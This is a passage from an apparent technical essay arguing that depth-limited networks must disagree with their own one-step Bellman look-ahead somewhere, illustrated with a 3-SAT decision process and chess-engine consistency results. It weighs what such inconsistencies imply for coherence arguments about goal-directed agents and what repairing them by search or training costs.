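Only the last policy is incoherent in the sense that only a constant utility function fits it. A shallow network can easily avoid this. For example, it can check whether setting every variable to 1 satisfies the formula, choose that assignment if so, and give up otherwise. This policy misses many solvable formulas, but it is optimal for someone who values giving up as much as success. The depth limit rules out optimal behavior for the original reward, but it does not force incoherence, even by this strict standard.

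### How wrong values show up in look-ahead

A more definite result is possible if we fix the reward. Suppose a network estimates the value of each state. We can compare its estimate for one state with a one-step look-ahead. For each action, we run the network on the possible next states, average its estimates by probability and add the immediate reward. The look-ahead value is the highest of these totals. The Bellman equation requires it to equal the network's estimate for the original state, and the gap between the two is the disagreement at that state.

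In a finite-horizon problem, estimates that always agree with look-ahead are the true values. No rewards follow the last step, so look-ahead there uses only the actual rewards, and estimates that agree with it must be correct. Look-ahead at the previous step uses these correct estimates, so the estimates at that step must also be correct, and the same argument applies at each earlier step. A network that cannot represent the true values must therefore disagree with its own look-ahead somewhere.

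The size of the disagreement depends on how wrong the estimates are. Let e(s, h) be the size of the error in state s at step h, and δ(s, h) the size of the disagreement there. Errors in the next estimates can change the look-ahead total by no more than their largest average under any action, so

e(s, h) ≤ δ(s, h) + max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · e(s′, h + 1).

Some possible next state must therefore have an error of at least e(s, h) − δ(s, h). Repeating the argument from that state gives a path. If the error is D at the start and H steps remain, it must fall to 0 by the end of the path, so the disagreements along the path add up to at least D. At least one reachable state then has a disagreement of D/H or more.

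In the 3-SAT process, the depth limit forces D to be large. Once the player decides to go on, the position is worth either 1 or 0. If a network's estimates were always wrong by less than 0.5, comparing them with 0.5 would solve 3-SAT. So if TC0 and NP differ, every fixed-depth network is wrong by at least 0.5 for some formulas.

For example, suppose a formula is true only if all four of its variables are 1. After the player goes on, five steps remain, four to set the variables and one to collect the reward. If the network estimates the position's value as 0.5 when it is really 1, then D = 0.5 and H = 5, so the disagreement must be at least 0.1 in some reachable state. The table gives two possible sets of estimates along the correct path, assuming the network correctly assigns 0 to any position where a variable has been set to 0.

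| Next step | Error spread out: estimate / look-ahead | Error in one place: estimate / look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| set u1 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| set u2 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| set u3 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| set u4 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 1 |
| collect the reward | 0.9 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

A real network could handle four variables with a lookup table. With 999 variables, 1,000 steps remain and the guaranteed disagreement is 0.0005. That would be hard to distinguish from noise in the estimates.

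The result also applies to a network that outputs only actions, if we replace the estimate with the average reward the policy earns from each state. If the policy earns D less than the optimal policy over H steps, there is a reachable state where taking a different action once and then returning to the policy gains at least D/H on average. For a fixed reward, any suboptimal policy is therefore inconsistent with look-ahead based on its own future play. But checking a state this way means playing out the rest of the episode, which can take H forward passes in sequence.

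### Easy to confirm, hard to find

In the 3-SAT process, confirming a disagreement takes three forward passes, one for the current position and one for each of the two positions that can follow it. The passes can run in parallel, so a shallow circuit can do the check. This depends on the rewards being easy to compute, unlike those in the cup game.

Finding a state to check can be much harder. Suppose a network estimates 0 until every variable is set, then 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. After the player goes on, the network disagrees with its look-ahead only in positions where one variable is left and the right choice makes the formula true. The disagreement there is 1, the largest possible, but finding such a position means finding a solution to the formula. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can always do this.

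An agent's own play is more likely to reveal that an estimate is too high than that it is too low. If the estimate is too high, the path in the proof follows the actions that look-ahead recommends, so an agent that acts on look-ahead will run into the disagreement as it plays. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) proves a related result for a policy that always takes the highest-valued action. The estimate for such a policy can be far from what the policy earns only if the disagreements along its own path are large. If the estimate is too low, the path in the proof follows the optimal actions, which the agent may never take, so it may not encounter the disagreement.

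Small disagreements across many tested states are weak evidence that the values are right. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) studied this for the values of a fixed policy with discounting in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, most of the error cancels when one estimate is compared with the next. With a discount factor of 0.99, estimates that are all 100 too high produce a disagreement of only 1. If the data leave out even one relevant state, the estimates can satisfy the Bellman equation at every recorded state and still be wrong by any amount.

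Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They ran several methods on a million transitions from the policy being evaluated. The method that directly minimized disagreement had the lowest disagreement, but its value estimates were less accurate than those of a method that repeatedly fitted the network to its own earlier look-ahead.

An agent can choose the right actions even when its value estimates are wrong. For example, adding 10 to every estimate for step 3 violates the Bellman equation but changes none of the agent's choices. Wentworth's argument that a system whose values violate the equation does not maximize any utility over final outcomes is therefore too strong as a claim about behavior. In Feng and Zhong's circuit-value process, a shallow policy acts optimally even though no shallow network can compute the value of every position if TC0 and P differ.

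### What it costs to repair

Shah notes that an agent may leave an inconsistency in place because fixing it would not be worthwhile. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah's broader argument and holds that coherence does push agents towards pursuing goals. How far it could push an agent of limited depth depends partly on how much computation look-ahead requires.

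One step of look-ahead is sometimes enough to correct a policy's mistake. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined puzzles where a chess network's policy misses the winning move. The network's value estimate also misses the win in the original position, but after the winning move, it favors the player who made it in 97.0% of these puzzles. The average estimated chance of winning at that point is 75.6%. Evaluating the position after each legal move would probably correct many of these mistakes, but it requires one forward pass per move.

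Choosing actions by look-ahead instead of by the network's immediate output is a form of policy improvement, but in general it only replaces the errors in the current estimate with errors from later states. For the network that estimates 0 until every variable is set, one step of look-ahead corrects the estimates when one variable is left, and the disagreement moves to positions with two variables left. With k steps, it moves to positions with k + 1 left.

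Each extra step doubles the number of positions to evaluate. For a solvable formula with 20 variables, looking 10 steps past the decision to continue requires 1,024 evaluations, and the agent's first choice is still wrong. Looking 20 steps ahead corrects that choice but requires about a million evaluations.

Whether complete look-ahead is worthwhile depends on how much reward is deducted for each evaluation. Suppose half of all formulas are solvable. Always giving up earns 0.5, while complete look-ahead earns an average of 0.75 before deductions, or 0.25 more. If the deduction is a millionth of a unit, complete look-ahead is better than giving up for formulas with up to 17 variables. Making the deduction a thousand times smaller raises the limit only to 27. A good 3-SAT solver would remain worthwhile for much larger formulas, but if its running time still grew faster than the reward at stake,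 giving up would again be better beyond some size.

Discounting makes partial repairs more useful. With a discount factor of 0.9, seven steps of look-ahead cut the largest possible error by slightly more than half, but with two actions per step they multiply the computation by 128.

In chess, search removes inconsistencies gradually. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared Leela Chess Zero's evaluations of 400,000 positions before and after its recommended move. Evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and playing the best move should hardly change them.

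| Positions searched per evaluation | Share of evaluations that shift by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% |
| 400 | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | under 0.01% |

If these shifts occurred independently, a player making 40 moves would encounter at least one in about 73% of games without search, and in about 1.2% of games with a search of 400 positions per evaluation. Not every shift loses the game, but some are serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's recommended move allowed a mating attack, which cut Black's estimated chance of winning from 68% to 0.

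Further search helps less and less. Fluri and colleagues found that increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 positions, reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, a tenfold reduction would take roughly 13 to 78 times as much search. Random sampling also understates how many failures exist. In Fluri and colleagues' tests for positions whose evaluation changed after the board was rotated or reflected, a search designed to find failures found up to nine times more than random sampling did.

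Developers can also do some of the look-ahead during training. The policy in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* learned to predict the result of a search, so it can reproduce many of the search's corrections in a single pass. Repeating this training can remove more disagreements, but if TC0 and NP differ, it cannot remove all of them from the 3-SAT process.
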